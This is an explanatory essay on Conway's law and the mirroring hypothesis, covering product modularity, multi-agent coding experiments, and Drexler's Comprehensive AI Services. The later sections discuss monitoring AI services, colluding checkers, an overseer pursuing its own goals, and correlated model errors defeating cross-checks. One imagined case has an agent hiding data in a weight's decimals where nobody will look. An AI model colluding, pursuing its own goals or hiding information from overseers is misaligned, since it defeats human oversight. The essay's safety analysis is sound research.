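Liu separately counted 104 articles, including conceptual ones. About 79% of those on work within firms supported mirroring at least under certain conditions, as did 79% of those on relations between firms and 72% of those on whole industries. Counting only the articles that supported it without such conditions lowers these figures to 63%, 59% and 47%. Support is weakest for industries in this count but strongest for them among Colfer and Baldwin's descriptive studies, so a review's result depends on which articles it includes and how it classifies them.

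Much of the disagreement, according to Liu, comes from different definitions of modularity. Many researchers judge it by whether the interfaces between components follow a standard. But if one firm designed the front halves of an aircraft's body and engine, and another designed the back halves, a standard for the border between their work would hardly reduce their need to talk. Having one firm design the body and the other the engine would reduce it much more. A study that looked only for standards could treat the two divisions as equally modular.

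Sorkun and Furlan (2017), in *Product and Organizational Modularity*, reviewed studies of whether modular products lead to modular organizations. They found more papers critical of the idea than papers that confirmed it. Neither the industry, the level of analysis nor the measures of modularity explained whether a paper was critical or confirming. This is evidence against attributing all the disagreement to methods, although the two tests of open-source projects still differ.

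They concluded that mirroring depends on six factors:

- how quickly the components' technologies change and how much they differ
- how new the product's architecture is
- how complex the architecture is
- how widely the necessary skills are spread among suppliers
- how intense the rivalry is among leading firms and among suppliers
- how much transport and storage cost

The first three affect how well people can understand the dependencies, which fits the explanation based on attention. Rivalry and logistics can shape an organization in ways that have little to do with the product's internal dependencies. For example, a firm might make a bulky part next to its assembly plant because the part is expensive to move.

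Sorkun and Furlan looked for the six factors only in the critical papers. If the products in the other papers were just as new or complex, these factors would not explain why mirroring failed. To find out, researchers would need to look for them in both groups.

Burton, Sarpong and O'Regan go further in *Architectural correspondence, architectural misting and innovation*, stating that most studies of mirroring across firms find it difficult to sustain or even undesirable. Firms can mirror without benefiting from it, so this need not contradict Colfer and Baldwin's table, in which 13 of 17 descriptive studies of buyers and suppliers found mirroring. Of the performance results for buyers and suppliers in the same review, 17 favour mirroring and 18 favour partial mirroring or count against mirroring.

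A study's findings can also depend on when it was done. Burton and colleagues describe research on British financial services between the mid-1980s and 2014, in which periods of mirroring and mismatch followed changes in technology and regulation. A study conducted at a single point in that period could have found either mirroring or mismatch.

### Complexity, knowledge and customers

In *Grounding the “mirroring hypothesis”*, Querbes and Frenken (2018) used a theoretical model to work out when mirroring should help. Their NK model represents a product as *N* components, with the performance of each depending on *K* others. Organizations that mirrored the product perfectly did well only when it had many components and low complexity. Imperfect mirroring worked better for products with few components and high complexity.

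Limited attention may explain part of this. If each of 60 components depends on five others, the product has 300 of the 3,540 possible dependencies, so mirroring lets people avoid more than nine-tenths of the possible contacts. With only six components, each depending on five others, all 30 possible dependencies exist, and mirroring lets people avoid none. Researchers can test this model's prediction, but the model is not evidence about real firms.

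Leo (2019) argues in *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization* that a modular organization needs both standard interfaces and knowledge of how the components interact. This would explain premature modularization. The argument risks being circular, because whenever a modular organization fails, one can say afterwards that it knew too little. A fair test therefore has to measure the knowledge in advance.

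Leo (2022), in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, tested a different condition by keeping the architecture the same. The study covered 173 American firms (177 business units) that built complete computers using Intel's x86 standard. These firms could buy nearly every component ready-made, so the usual version of the hypothesis implies that they had no need to develop any. Yet about half developed or modified hardware or software, or worked with a software supplier to optimize or certify its product.

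Leo and two industry experts rated how much each unit's customers needed performance and reliability, from 1 to 10. Each extra point for reliability multiplied the odds that a unit did such work by about 1.9, and each extra point for performance multiplied them by about 1.4. These estimates allowed for the number of employees, military certification and whether the firm also sold components.

The proposed reason is fine-tuning. A firm may have to adjust its network and database settings together to get the most out of a computer that runs a busy website. The standard interfaces stay the same, but the people making the adjustments have to know what happens inside the components.

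The evidence for this is indirect. The study measured whether firms developed or modified components, not whether the people who worked on them talked to each other. The same three raters judged both the customers' needs and the firms' activities, largely from product catalogues and other marketing material. A firm that advertises its custom engineering probably also advertises its reliability, which could make the two look more closely related than they are.

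Leo interprets the result as reduced mirroring because all the computers have the same modular architecture. But if changing one component's settings may require changing another's, the components depend on each other even though their interface follows a standard. In that case, firms that do this work themselves are mirroring dependencies that the standard does not cover.

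## Software written by groups of AI agents

If mirroring saves attention, as Colfer and Baldwin argue, it might weaken when a system's makers don't share people's limits. An AI coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs. Developers now often have several agents work on one program, so agents need to divide the work too.

### Which human limits agents share

A language model can use only the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words). *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these windows, which can hold millions of tokens, with human working memory, which holds about seven items. But the model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless other software stores it.

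A large context window does not remove the need to choose what goes into it. *Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calls irrelevant text in the window a main source of failure. It also says that agents often have no explicit agreement about what one will supply to another, so they have to guess.

| | Human developers | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Working memory** | A few items | Up to millions of tokens, though too much text can make results worse |
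| **Long-term memory** | Years, including reasons nobody wrote down | Only what someone stores outside the model |
| **Adding workers** | Recruitment and training | Starting another copy |
| **Communication** | Whoever they choose to call | Whatever channels and files the system gives them |
| **Rewriting code** | Slow | Fast, but someone still has to check the result |

The last row matters most for Conway's law, because an organization's imprint on a design should fade sooner if the design is cheap to change. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, argue that agents make writing code cheap without doing the same for checking it. They express the limit on a project with one person in charge roughly as

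*Accepted changes per day ≤ min(D, I, V, B)*

where *D* is the limit set by how far the work can be divided, and *I*, *V* and *B* are the limits set by integration, verification and budget. If agents can write 40 changes a day and the developer can check only 10, doubling the number of agents just makes the queue longer. Moving a badly placed boundary could therefore still be expensive.

Divisions between people can also carry over to their agents. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies programmers who share a codebase and each delegate a separate task to their own agent. By default, each agent has information only about its own requirement, so information is divided among the agents in the same way that tasks are divided among the programmers.

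### Two agents writing one class

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested what happens when two agents write interdependent code without communicating. The 51 tasks came from ClassEval, a benchmark in which a model writes a complete Python class. A class combines data with the functions that use it, called methods. If one method stores job advertisements in a list and another looks for them in a dictionary (a table in which records are looked up by key), each may be correct on its own, but they won't work together.

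Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 wrote alternate methods of each class without seeing the constructor's code. One was told always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries, to imitate the different habits of separate developers. A program then pasted their methods together. For comparison, a single agent with neither instruction wrote the whole class and could see the constructor. The experiment used four levels of detail in the specification and measured the share of tests the code passed.

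| Specification | One agent | Two agents | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30 |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 35 |
| Simplified descriptions that do not name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% | 30 |
| Only the methods' names and parameters | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31 |

More detail helped both arrangements but did not close the gap between them. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results, with gaps of 26 to 39 points.

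Chacón Sartori concludes that specifications need to name the data structures, for example "add to the job_listings list" rather than just "publish positions". The results suggest that worked examples matter more. Removing the examples lowered the two agents' score by 15 points with Sonnet and 24 with Haiku. The next step, which removed the data structures' names and simplified the descriptions, lowered it by only about 7 and 5 points.

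A further experiment on 50 tasks separated the effect of hiding the constructor from the effect of splitting the work. The results are averages over the four levels of detail.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One agent** | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| **Two agents** | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor lowered scores by 11 to 15 points, and splitting the work lowered them by 16 to 20. Chacón Sartori attributes the larger loss to the difficulty of coordinating and argues that the opposite instructions did not cause it. But the experiment did not include two agents without those instructions, or one agent with them. An agent told always to use dictionaries may do so even when it can see that the constructor has set up a list. The two agents also ran at a setting that makes a model's output more random. The experiment shows that conflicting habits lower scores,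 but it can't show how much two agents would lose without them.

### Repairing the conflicts

Chacón Sartori then asked a third agent to merge the code that the two agents had written from names and parameters alone, and varied the information that the third agent received.

| What the merging agent received | Tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| Names and parameters only | 52.7% |
| Names and parameters, with a report of conflicts | 52.7% |
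| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification, with a report of conflicts | 82.3% |

When the merging agent had the full specification, the merged code passed 88.3% of the tests, as much as the code of a single agent that had worked from that specification throughout. Chacón Sartori takes this as support for investing in specifications. However, the merging agent could see the whole task and rewrite anything, so the repair amounted to giving the job back to one author. Two agents working separately from the same full specification passed only 58.2% of the tests.

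The report of conflicts came from a program that compared the structure of the two agents' code. When the specification gave only names and parameters, 97% of the classes the program flagged failed most of their tests. But 43 of the 51 classes failed at that level of detail, so flagging classes at random would have been right 84% of the time. The program also missed a third of those failures. It cannot detect, for instance, when both agents use dictionaries but name the keys differently.

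### An unstated interface and a missing conversation

The two agents were much like Conway's groups that never talk. Their methods had to share data, but nobody had told them how to store it, and they had no way to consult each other. Each relied on its own assumption, as Lucent's developers in Germany and Britain did when their specifications left out details.

Conway, however, expected a system to lack a link between parts whose designers hadn't talked. Here, the experimenter had already decided that the methods would depend on each other, so the missing conversation led to faults in the intended design. This is closer to the undiscussed loads in Pratt & Whitney's engine. Test scores also can't show whether an architecture copies an organization.

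Alternating the methods was a deliberately bad way to divide the work, chosen to create as many dependencies between the agents as possible. Parnas's flowchart division, with its shared tables, has the same weakness. If one agent had written the storage and the other had called its functions, they would have needed to agree only on the functions' names, parameters and behaviour, and the gap might have been much smaller.

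Copies of one model also have an advantage over human strangers because they may make the same assumption without communicating. The opposite instructions in the experiment removed most of that advantage. Outside the experiment, agents could sometimes produce matching interfaces without any tie between them, which would weaken mirroring.

Developers can also open a communication channel between agents far more easily than managers can reorganize departments. Alternatively, they can use a rule to coordinate the agents. *AECP* (2026) proposes a system that checks each agent's work against the latest agreed interface. If the interface changes, agents whose code depends on it must read the revision before they finish. Like Pratt & Whitney's requirements document, the agreed interface covers only the dependencies that somebody has written down.

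The number of messages between agents is a poor guide to which parts of their code depend on each other. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) gave no agent in a team the whole specification, so the team could recover it only by communicating. In one experiment with eight agents and a four-part task, the four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything.

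### Contradictions in coding agents' instructions

Human organizations may also shape the agents themselves. A system prompt is the standing instructions a vendor gives a model before the user's request. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) asked a series of language models to read the system prompts of three coding agents and note anything interesting.

| | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Gemini CLI (Google) |
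| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Structure** | One long document | Short and simple | Assembled from modules |
| **Lines** | 1,490 | 298 | 245 |
| **Models that read it** | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| **Observations** | 116 | 15 | 21 |
| **Observations per 100 lines** | 7.8 | 5.0 | 8.6 |

Mason also divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and labelled 21 conflicts and overlaps by hand. Four were direct contradictions. One part of the prompt told the agent always to use a to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving and submitting code told it never to. Another 13 were rules repeated in two or three places in slightly different words.

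Gemini CLI's most serious problem arose from the interaction of two modules. One saved users' preferences, and the other summarized long conversations in a fixed format that had no field for those preferences. On Mason's reading of the text, every summary would delete the saved preferences, although each module did its own job correctly.

Mason calls this Conway's law in a new medium and says that Claude Code's prompt "reads like the output of separate teams", but the paper contains no data on who wrote the prompts. Mason infers separate teams from the contradictions and then uses the teams to explain them. One person adding instructions over several months could produce the same kind of contradictions, and Mason says elsewhere that the parts may just date from different times.

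Mason attributes contradictions in Claude Code's prompt to separate teams. Authorship records could test this claim, but the prompt came from a published software package. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI keep their prompts in open-source repositories, where researchers could look up who changed each part. A later version of Claude Code's prompt had 12 sections, while the earlier one had none, and many of the tool definitions had moved out of the text. It would be useful to know whether the team had also changed or someone had just tidied up the document.

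The evidence that a prompt's structure determines its faults is also thin, because it comes from only one prompt of each kind. In an October 2026 correction, Mason acknowledged that nobody had recorded a human verdict on each of the 152 observations. The models could not confirm one another's observations either, because each had instructions not to repeat earlier ones.

### Agent groups modelled on companies

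Some designers of agent groups have deliberately copied human organizations. The best-known early examples, ChatDev and MetaGPT, date from 2023. According to *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), ChatDev simulates a software company whose designers, developers and testers are agents that talk to each other. MetaGPT gives its agents standard procedures and has them exchange structured documents instead of chatting freely.

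Supporters of using groups of AI agents expect specialized agents to check each other's work and handle larger projects. ChatDev showed the idea was feasible, but *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (2025) points out that ChatDev did not systematically compare ways of organizing the work.

Wang and colleagues think it is a mistake to organize agents like a company. In their view, modules, information hiding and the division of labour exist mainly to reduce the load on human working memory. Agents have plenty of working memory but no lasting memory, so hiding part of a system from them withholds information they could have used and can't recall from earlier work. At each handover between roles, the next agent also receives only a summary, in ordinary language, of what the previous one had in its context.

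In one imagined case, a vague request reaches an agent acting as product manager, which invents a detailed feature. The developer agent builds the feature because it doesn't know about past decisions that would contradict it, and the tester agent approves it. In another, a module's interface hides the expiry dates of food. An agent that needs a date encodes it in the decimals of a weight, sending 1.250001719842 kg instead of 1.25 kg. A later agent rounds the weight and erases the date. The dependency on the date still exists, but the module boundary has moved it to a place where nobody will look for it.

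Their alternative resembles the coordination through code that Colfer and Baldwin call stigmergy. Agents would see the whole codebase, and the codebase would carry signals to guide them. For example, each module *n* would have a warning level

*V(n) = αD(n) + βω(n)*

where *D* measures how much other code depends on the module, *ω* is how often it changes, and *α* and *β* are weights. Agents would try to make their changes where *V* is low.

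Wang and colleagues report no experiment, and the evidence from other studies is mixed. Chacón Sartori's single agent did better than two and lost 11 points when it could not see the constructor, which supports Wang and colleagues' view. *Collaborative LLM Agents for C4 Software Architecture Design Automation* (2025) found that a single agent produced clearer, more consistent and more feasible architecture diagrams than a group of agents, but the group's diagrams were broader and more complex.

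The objection also gives too little weight to the other purpose of information hiding, keeping a change within one module. If every module depends on the layout of a shared table, an agent that can read them all still has to edit them all when the layout changes, and somebody has to check every edit. Wang and colleagues accept that modules help with verification and accountability, but they still want agents to see inside them, and they think some boundaries may be unnecessary.

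### Does the agents' organization shape the code?

A test of Conway's law among agents would vary how they are organized and measure the architecture of the software they produce. The closest experiment is *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), which compared single agents with a main agent that delegated work to subagents. At equal cost, the best group arrangement scored higher than every single-agent one. Other factors the study examined explained part of this lead, and only modularity was consistent with the rest.

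That result suggests that groups write more modular code and benefit from it, but the study defines modularity as how finely the code is divided into files, classes and functions. A program split into many small files can still have a high propagation cost. The study would need a dependency matrix to show whether the groups' modules were also more independent.

The organization did not clearly come before the design. In one case, the main agent wrote the core of the program and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Because the same agent planned both the design and the division of labour, a match between them would not show which shaped the other.

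The study also suggests why rewriting code can cause problems even when it takes little effort. Agents sometimes edited code that every input passes through, typically by adding an error check, and the program then rejected valid inputs for other features. Such edits caused 15 of the 22 breakages with a known cause in the group runs and 15 of the 27 in the single-agent runs. In 14 of the 15 group cases, the agent had run its own tests after the edit, but none of the tests used an input that the edit rejected. Dividing the program into modules had not removed the dependencies on shared code.

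Some systems reverse the direction of influence and organize the agents according to the existing code. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes one that measures properties of the code, including the depth of its dependencies and the coupling between its modules, and then chooses between one agent and several kinds of group. This implements Thompson's idea in software. Any match between code and organization in such a system would be a result of its design.

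Agha and Miqdad (2026) reviewed 31 articles on groups of agents and concluded that controlled comparisons were still lacking for software tasks. Their own experiment compared three arrangements at writing tests and did not cover system design.

### A test with four graphs

Wang and Liu propose a way to study mirroring in projects where people and agents work together. They would draw four networks and convert each into links between the same tasks or modules.

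| Network | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| Human communication | Which people talk to each other |
| Agent delegation | How people and agents divide and assign the work |
| Context dependency | Which work relies on the same information |
| Software dependency | Which parts depend on each other or change together |

They would then take parts of the software that depend on each other and ask whether the delegation and context networks help explain problems that human communication does not. They call this possibility the "Augmented Conway Effect hypothesis".

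Their running example is an online order system that uses "cancelled" both for orders that customers cancel and for those that close when payment takes too long. The company decides to call the second kind "expired". Suppose the server developer and the customer app developer discuss the change, but the app developer's agent still has the old definition in its context. The two developers are then linked in the communication network despite a gap in the context network. If such gaps predict conflicts even between people who talk, a study of human communication alone would miss part of the organization.

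Wang and Liu have not tested the hypothesis. Most of the outcomes they suggest measuring, such as rework, delays and defects, would show whether a match improves results, not whether the organization shaped the design. The networks may also overlap simply because an agent usually opens the files that its own code refers to. Shared context will then tend to follow software dependencies, whichever came first.

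Researchers could avoid this problem by fixing the agents' channels before any code exists. *OpenCollab* (2026) provides software for doing so. In one arrangement, a central agent can exchange messages with each of two coders, but the coders cannot message each other. An experimenter could randomly assign many teams to this arrangement or to one in which the coders can talk, and give every team the same specification. Conway's law predicts fewer working links between the coders' modules when the coders cannot talk, unless the central agent passes on what they need to know. Unlike in the studies of human developers, the experimenter could record every message and repeat the project hundreds of times.

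## Where the boundaries between AI services would fall

The product being divided can also be an AI system. A company that sells an AI assistant may build it as a single system or assemble it from a dozen parts, and it may buy some of them from other firms. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI will consist largely of such parts.

### Many services instead of one agent

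Researchers concerned about advanced AI had often pictured a single agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could perform almost any intellectual task, improve itself and pursue its own goals. Drexler, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, many services together cover the same range of tasks, and each performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service translates a text and then stops, even if it contains extensive knowledge of chemistry or history. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can take on new tasks even though no single system can do everything.

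Drexler offers the model both as a description of how people already develop AI and as advice to keep developing it that way. The description could be right even if companies put the boundaries between services in arbitrary places, but much of the advice works only if the services are actually separate.

He expects services to be "neither atomized nor monolithic", and expects high-level services to call on narrower ones. In a service that designs machines, for instance, one component would talk to the client, another would turn the client's wishes into a formal specification, and others would propose, simulate and score designs.

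Drexler reasons from the structure of knowledge. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations overlap little, so specialists can learn them in parallel and need to exchange little information at work. He thinks a single system that did all four would have the same division internally, where nobody could see it.

He supports this with the example of human organizations, where specialists together achieve what no individual could. Conway's law weakens that evidence. Companies divide work partly because people learn slowly, as Drexler notes, and partly for reasons unrelated to the task, such as wages or habit. So the departments of a chemical company are a poor guide to where the boundaries would fall in a system that can learn chemistry and finance together.

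Drexler's other example is a translation system in which one component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, called experts, out of a pool of thousands. The experts all had the same structure at first, but during training they came to specialize in particular features of grammar and meaning without a manager assigning the specialties.

This is good evidence that some divisions of labour can suit a task better than others, regardless of who builds the system. But the designers had already decided to use separate experts, and the specialties that emerged were too peculiar for a firm to sell as services. Drexler himself expects the best divisions between areas of expertise to be soft, because a component that translates chemistry textbooks would benefit from another component's knowledge of mathematics.

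### Safety benefits that depend on separation

Developers often can't tell how a neural network reaches its results, but Drexler argues that they can still control a system of such networks by controlling what passes between them. A service can't use or pass on information it never received and can't infer, even if nobody understands how it works inside.

Developers can also monitor which services call which others. In Drexler's example, a system that organizes food production might well use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request to a service that can synthesize nerve poisons should set off an alarm.

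That alarm works only if the food system can't design the poison itself. Drexler suggests giving a system access to an efficient outside tool while developers train it. If they also penalize wasted computation, training won't favor building the same ability into the system, and its calls to the tool will be visible from outside.

Separate services could also check each other. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion difficult: many participants, different histories and objectives, little knowledge of one another's actions, and a plan that fails if any of them refuses to join. Designers can create these conditions by having several systems propose answers and several others criticize them.

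### Ngo's objections

Ngo (2019) wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* after discussing the model with Drexler several times. He thinks the model faces a dilemma because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo uses his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide among AI services. While writing, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and this impression changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

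Ngo accepts that advanced AI may have modules, but he objects to modules whose jobs and interfaces people must specify or at least understand. In end-to-end training, developers train a whole system to turn raw input into a final result, and the system learns its own internal divisions. Ngo points out that this method was already outperforming other approaches, and that the divisions it produces may make no sense to people. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the term would offer no assurance of safety.

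Drexler's report partly explains where the boundaries between AI services would fall. End-to-end training suits a single task with a clear measure of success, but a general system has many tasks with different inputs and aims, such as driving a car and making witty conversation. A separate component can also learn from wider experience than one task provides. Children often chase balls in playgrounds but rarely across roads, so a car may drive more safely with a component that has learned about people in many settings.

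The playground example also supports Ngo's case because it shows the value of sharing one component among many tasks. Ngo argues that people use mostly the same mental faculties for everything they do. If most services need the same understanding of language and people, a developer may save money by building that understanding once. A system that could also learn new tasks quickly would no longer be a bounded service.

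Ngo's other main objection concerns the overseer, the system that decides which services to use and in what order. The overseer would need broad knowledge of the world to combine services for unfamiliar tasks, and it may take a long time to carry out a complex plan. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them, even if each was harmless alone. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, so the question is again whether a divided system can compete.

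Drexler warns that even separate services, when connected, could develop unintended behaviour resembling an agent's, and he calls for research on how to prevent it.

Both men could be right at different times. Ngo agrees that services may replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. Developers can assemble a working product from existing parts, then replace it with an integrated one once they have enough data and computing power. Early boundaries between services would then reflect which parts were available first rather than how the task divides.

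### Three places a boundary could come from

Some boundaries between AI services will probably follow function, regardless of who builds them. A service that charges a card, for example, needs an amount, a currency and proof of permission, but not the conversation that led to the purchase. Similarly, the interface between air conditioning and engine cooling in cars was about equally stable for two different carmakers.

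Competition could favour such boundaries, as it eventually favoured better designs of chip-printing machines. Buyers of AI services may be able to switch supplier more easily than chipmakers could. But buyers can compare prices and demonstrations much more easily than rare failures between services, so a badly placed boundary could survive if it rarely causes visible problems.

There is also good reason to expect the boundaries between AI services to follow the organizations that build them. Firms and open-source communities have written differently structured programs for the same purpose, and carmakers gave suppliers whole modules before anyone understood the modules' dependencies. AI companies may be even more likely to divide work too early, because their models' abilities keep changing and a division that is sensible one year may be poor the next.

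*A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that companies usually assemble AI along existing organizational boundaries. Business units own the results, developers encode the workflow, platform teams choose the models, and operations staff control the machines. The paper gives no data for this, though most of its authors work for the consultancy PwC and may have seen many such projects.

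They accept these boundaries and propose contracts that state who owns each part, what it must provide and how often it may change. A business procedure might change within hours, while the computing platform beneath it stays the same for years. Separating the two follows Parnas's advice to hide decisions that are likely to change, so a boundary between departments can also be useful in the design.

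It has not yet been proven useful. Liu and colleagues have specified, but not run, an experiment to test whether a company can add new abilities without affecting how the system responds to extra computing capacity, and add capacity without changing what the abilities do. Their software behaved as specified in all 1,024 artificial cases they tried, which shows only that it follows its own rules.

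The remaining possibility is that there is no boundary, and Drexler's report contains an example. Researchers at Google took a system designed for one pair of languages and, with little modification, trained it to translate between twelve pairs. It had 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), no more than the version for a single pair, and came reasonably close to the performance of the best specialized systems. Sentences with the same meaning had similar representations inside it, whatever their language. A company with a separate team for each pair could easily have believed it was supplying twelve distinct services.

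*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticizes the report for neglecting foundation models, which a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts to many uses. The essay says the report gave the impression that people would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though it concedes that Drexler may not have meant this.

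Training a large model is expensive, so a developer may put its money and its best engineers into one model and serve every market with it. A single organization producing a single system is consistent with Conway's law. But it does not prove that the tasks lack natural boundaries, which may exist where the developer had no reason to look.

### Boundaries in present systems

Current systems can have all three kinds of boundary at once. A developer can sell one general model as a programming assistant, a translator and a customer-service agent by changing its instructions, tools and permissions. These products have different names and perhaps different sales teams, but they all run on the same neural network.

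Other boundaries run between a model and the tools it uses. According to Zhang and Qu, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI applications a standard way to find and connect to outside tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents in different applications advertise their abilities and coordinate long tasks. A hotel chain could use MCP to let any assistant search its rooms, and a travel agency could use A2A to hand a customer's visa application to another firm's specialist agent.

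Such protocols make it easier to connect separate services but can't show that the boundaries between them are in the right places. The hotel chain will probably put its boundary around the data it owns, whether or not that is a sensible place to divide a traveller's problem. A standard message can also leave the meaning of a field undefined. A field called "check-in" might hold the earliest time a guest may arrive or the time this guest plans to arrive.

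Zhang and Qu describe a further difficulty in finding boundaries. In ordinary software, programmers decide in advance which parts call which others. Agents can choose a tool or form a temporary team while they work, and use everyday language to agree on what to exchange. A dependency matrix built from the source code would miss these connections. Researchers would have to build one from records of what the services did, and it might differ from one customer's request to the next.

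| Visible boundary | What it separates | What both sides may still share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two products from one AI developer | Instructions, tools and permissions | The model |
| An assistant and a firm's MCP server | Ownership of the code and data | Assumptions about what the data mean |
| Specialist agents from two firms | Staff, contracts and instructions | A model supplied by a third firm |

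### Different firms, the same mistakes

Suppose one firm sells an agent that books hotels and another sells an agent that checks bookings for errors. The firms have no organizational tie, but both agents depend on the same model from an outside developer. When that developer releases a new version, both agents may start making the same mistake on the same day.

A dependency matrix that lists only the two agents would have an empty cell between them. Adding the model as a third component shows that both agents depend on it. A buyer who relies on the mirroring hypothesis could therefore wrongly assume that agents from separate companies are independent products.

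Using models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed.

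A made-up example shows how this affects checking. Two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each, and each model gets 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10. If they also choose among the three wrong options at random, they will give the same wrong answer on about 3 of those. Now suppose the same questions are hard for both, so both are wrong on 40, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. A checker that trusts any answer they agree on will accept 24 wrong answers instead of about 3.

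Drexler's defence against collusion relies on differences between the systems. He mentions the argument that superintelligent agents might think so much alike that several would provide no better a check than one. The same worry applies to services that share a base model, because two services that make the same mistake will approve each other's work even if they never communicate.

### Testing a boundary

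Three tests can help to distinguish a functional boundary from an organizational one. Each can give the wrong answer by itself.

If independent developers draw a boundary between services in the same place, one group's history is unlikely to be the reason. The developers may still share an influence, such as a law, an industry standard or an earlier product. AI is another possible influence, because groups that ask the same model for advice on architecture may all get the same suggestion.

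*Does the boundary survive a merger or reorganization?* This test works only if the new owner has the time and money to redesign the services on both sides. The redesign may take years, so a boundary's survival through the first few months is weak evidence that it follows function. Even if the owner later combines the services, the reason could be to cut staff. Researchers should therefore also follow similar products whose owners did not change, for comparison.

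*Do changes and failures stay on one side?* For changes, the simplest measure is

*Spillover = changes that required a change on the other side / all changes to either side*

and researchers can count failures in the same way. They should also calculate the figure for each side, because a large service with many internal changes can make the total look better than it is. Low spillover is ambiguous if developers avoid useful changes because crossing the boundary is too much trouble, as some did at Lucent's two sites.

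The third test is the most useful for safety because it measures dependencies directly. The other two help explain where the boundary came from.

### A travel-booking assistant

A hypothetical assistant combines services from three firms. The search service finds flights and hotels, the payment service charges the customer, and the scheduling service checks the customer's calendar and adds the trip to it. The results below are invented to show how the tests work.

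For the first test, five groups each design such an assistant without knowing about the others. All five separate payment from the rest, but only two separate search from scheduling. The other three put both in one planning service, because the best flight depends on when the customer's last meeting ends and how long it takes to reach the airport. These three instead separate planning a trip from watching for delays after booking.

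The groups may have kept payment separate for a legal reason, since firms that handle card numbers must follow strict security rules. To check this, the researchers ask new groups to design an assistant for a company whose employees pay with internal travel credits. If most of these groups also keep payment separate, the rules are not the only reason.

In the second test, the search firm buys the other two and lets its engineers redesign everything. Two years later, they have merged search and scheduling but kept payment separate. Comparable assistants whose owners did not change still keep all three services separate. So the boundary between search and scheduling probably came more from the division between the old firms than from the task.

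For the third test, the researchers use records from the six months before the purchase, when the firms made 100 changes to search, 20 to payment and 50 to scheduling.

| Boundary | Changes that required one on the other side | Failures that spread to the other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search and scheduling | 60 of 150 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Search and payment | 6 of 120 (5%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
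| Payment and scheduling | 1 of 70 (1%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |

Search and scheduling fail the test on both counts. The boundary between payment and scheduling does well on both.

The boundary between search and payment is harder to judge. Only 5% of the changes crossed it (4 of 20 for payment and 2 of 100 for search), but 30% of the failures did. Most of these failures happened because a fare rose while the customer was deciding, and the payment service then charged the old price. No programmer had needed to change both services, and the records of changes did not show the problem.

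The firms can fix this without merging the two services by adding an expiry time to every fare and having the payment service reject any charge after that time. The dependency will still exist, but both sides will know about it. A functional boundary can have a few important dependencies across it as long as the interface covers them.

One kind of failure would not appear in the table. Suppose search and scheduling use the same base model, and its developer releases a version that reads "03/04" as 4 March when this customer means 3 April. Search finds a flight for 4 March, and scheduling confirms that the customer is free that day. Their agreement looks like a successful check, but both services misread the date because they share a model. The error did not spread from one service to the other, so researchers would have to look for failures that happen at the same time and trace them to a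 common component.

### Which safety claims need which kind of boundary

A company might cite the separation between these services to support many safety claims. Some of these claims require a functional boundary, others require only rules about ownership or access, and two require something else.

| Claim | What it requires | Is separate ownership or permission enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search can't charge a card directly | A payment service that refuses unauthorized requests | Yes, permission |
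| The hotel can't read the customer's calendar | Enforced limits on access to data | Yes, permission |
| Someone is answerable for a wrong charge | An identifiable owner | Yes, ownership |
| A service that passes its tests alone will be safe in the whole system | A functional boundary, with an interface that covers the important dependencies | No |
| A fault in one service won't harm the others | The same | No |
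| One service will catch another's mistakes | Errors with different causes | No |
| A record of requests will reveal a dangerous plan | Services that can't do the dangerous work themselves | No |

The claims about access can hold even when the boundary is poorly placed. A payment service can reject any charge the customer has not approved, whatever model the search service uses and whoever owns it. But this check controls only direct access. The search service could still lead the customer to approve a bad purchase, and Liu and colleagues cite research showing that components that are harmless separately can cause harm together. They recommend authorizing the whole sequence of actions as well as each component.

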